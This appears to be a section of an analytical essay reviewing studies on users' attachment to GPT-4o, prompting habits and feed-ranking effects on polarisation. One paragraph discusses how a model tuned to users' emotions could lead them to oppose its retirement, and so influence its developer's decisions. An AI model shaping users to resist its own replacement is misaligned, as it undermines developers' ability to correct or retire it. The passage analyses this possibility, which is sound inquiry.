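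*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) offers evidence on whether GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. The study ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with three OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini scored 8.83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give risky advice. If the models were equally empathetic, the protesters' sense of loss must have come from something else, possibly a change in their own standards.

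I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

An AI judge did all the scoring, using a tool from the first author's company, and all the models scored near the top of the scale. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o for most protesters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested the actual chat interfaces, found about three times as many negative behaviours per turn in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5, after adjusting for their strength. The successor did behave differently, so people could notice a difference even if they had not changed themselves.

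In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators with no stake in the dispute compared outputs from GPT-4o and from GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. As a group they favoured GPT-5, but one preferred GPT-4o overall and found it more authentic. This suggests that some people prefer GPT-4o's manner even if they haven't lost it as a companion, and such people would have been more likely to become attached to it.

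Attachment probably changed how some people judged GPT-5, but these studies can't show how many. The two explanations also overlap, since someone who has lost a comforting listener has lost something useful. A fair test would be to show the same unlabelled replies to long-term GPT-4o users and to similar people who had never used it.

Users who protested GPT-4o's retirement got the model back for six months. Keeman and Keeman cite one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's training rewarded GPT-4o for leading users to do this. But a model can affect its developer's decisions through its users in this way, without changing a reward function or a test.

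### Habits that form in a few sessions

People also get used to a chatbot in less emotional ways. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 sessions by 7,955 people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website in 2023 and 2024, in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. They looked only at the first message of each session and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it.

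Regular users kept bringing new kinds of request but soon stopped trying new phrasings. After i sessions, the average numbers of each were roughly

requests: 0.645·i + 0.9

phrasings: log(i + 0.77) + 0.45

After 20 sessions, that works out to about 14 kinds of request but only three or four phrasings. Different users settled on different phrasings, so they weren't all discovering the same best way to write a prompt.

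Users tended to keep the wording they started with. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Each of 13 such words and phrases was 6 to 49 times as common in the later sessions of users who had written it early. A comma or an arbitrary letter was only about twice as common.

Zhu and colleagues call this priming but concede that their data can't establish cause. Another explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline, but early use is also a fixed trait of each user, so the model can't fully separate its effect from that baseline. They also found that people with more varied early phrasing stayed longer, but curious people may both experiment more and stay longer.

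Users' prompting habits became less fixed when they changed models. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to the new model differed from their last messages to the old one about as much as a beginner's messages differ from one another. These people chose to switch, so they may have been more willing to experiment. Those who protested against GPT-5 did not choose the change, and Zhu and colleagues note that some found their usual prompts no longer worked as well. This adds a third possibility to the GPT-4o dispute, that a user's standards stay the same while their skills become so fitted to one model that they get worse results from every other model.

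The logs record how people ask, not how they rate the answers, so they don't show that early exchanges change anyone's standards. There is better causal evidence that how much people use AI depends partly on habit. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks were still using it less than a control group two weeks after the break ended. A developer who treats frequent use as a sign of approval is therefore partly measuring habit.

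### What feeds change

Social media feeds have shaped what people see for much longer than chatbots have, and researchers can experiment on feeds by changing how posts are ranked. The review *Opinion dynamics* describes two null results from 2023.

*Opinion dynamics* (2025) covers two experiments in which Facebook and Instagram users saw either less content from politically like-minded sources or less reshared content. Neither change measurably reduced the polarisation of their political attitudes, although experiments of this kind did strongly affect what people saw and engaged with.

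Newer experiments have found effects on attitudes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to re-rank posts without the platform's help. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up the feed made users feel more hostile toward the other party, and moving them down made users feel less hostile. The choice of posts may explain why the results differ from those of 2023, since a feed with fewer like-minded sources can still contain a lot of hostility.

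The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and compared the platforms' own ranking systems with five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. It found that a feed can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement, which weakens the argument that platforms must show people divisive posts to keep their attention.

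Feeds change what people see, and some change how people feel about their political opponents. Those feelings are part of how a person evaluates what they see, so someone who has come to dislike the other party more may well enjoy the next attack on it more. But polarisation surveys don't measure which posts people want. Engagement during an experiment doesn't show whether a feed has changed people's tastes either, because the groups are choosing from different feeds. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same posts afterwards and see whether they still chose differently.
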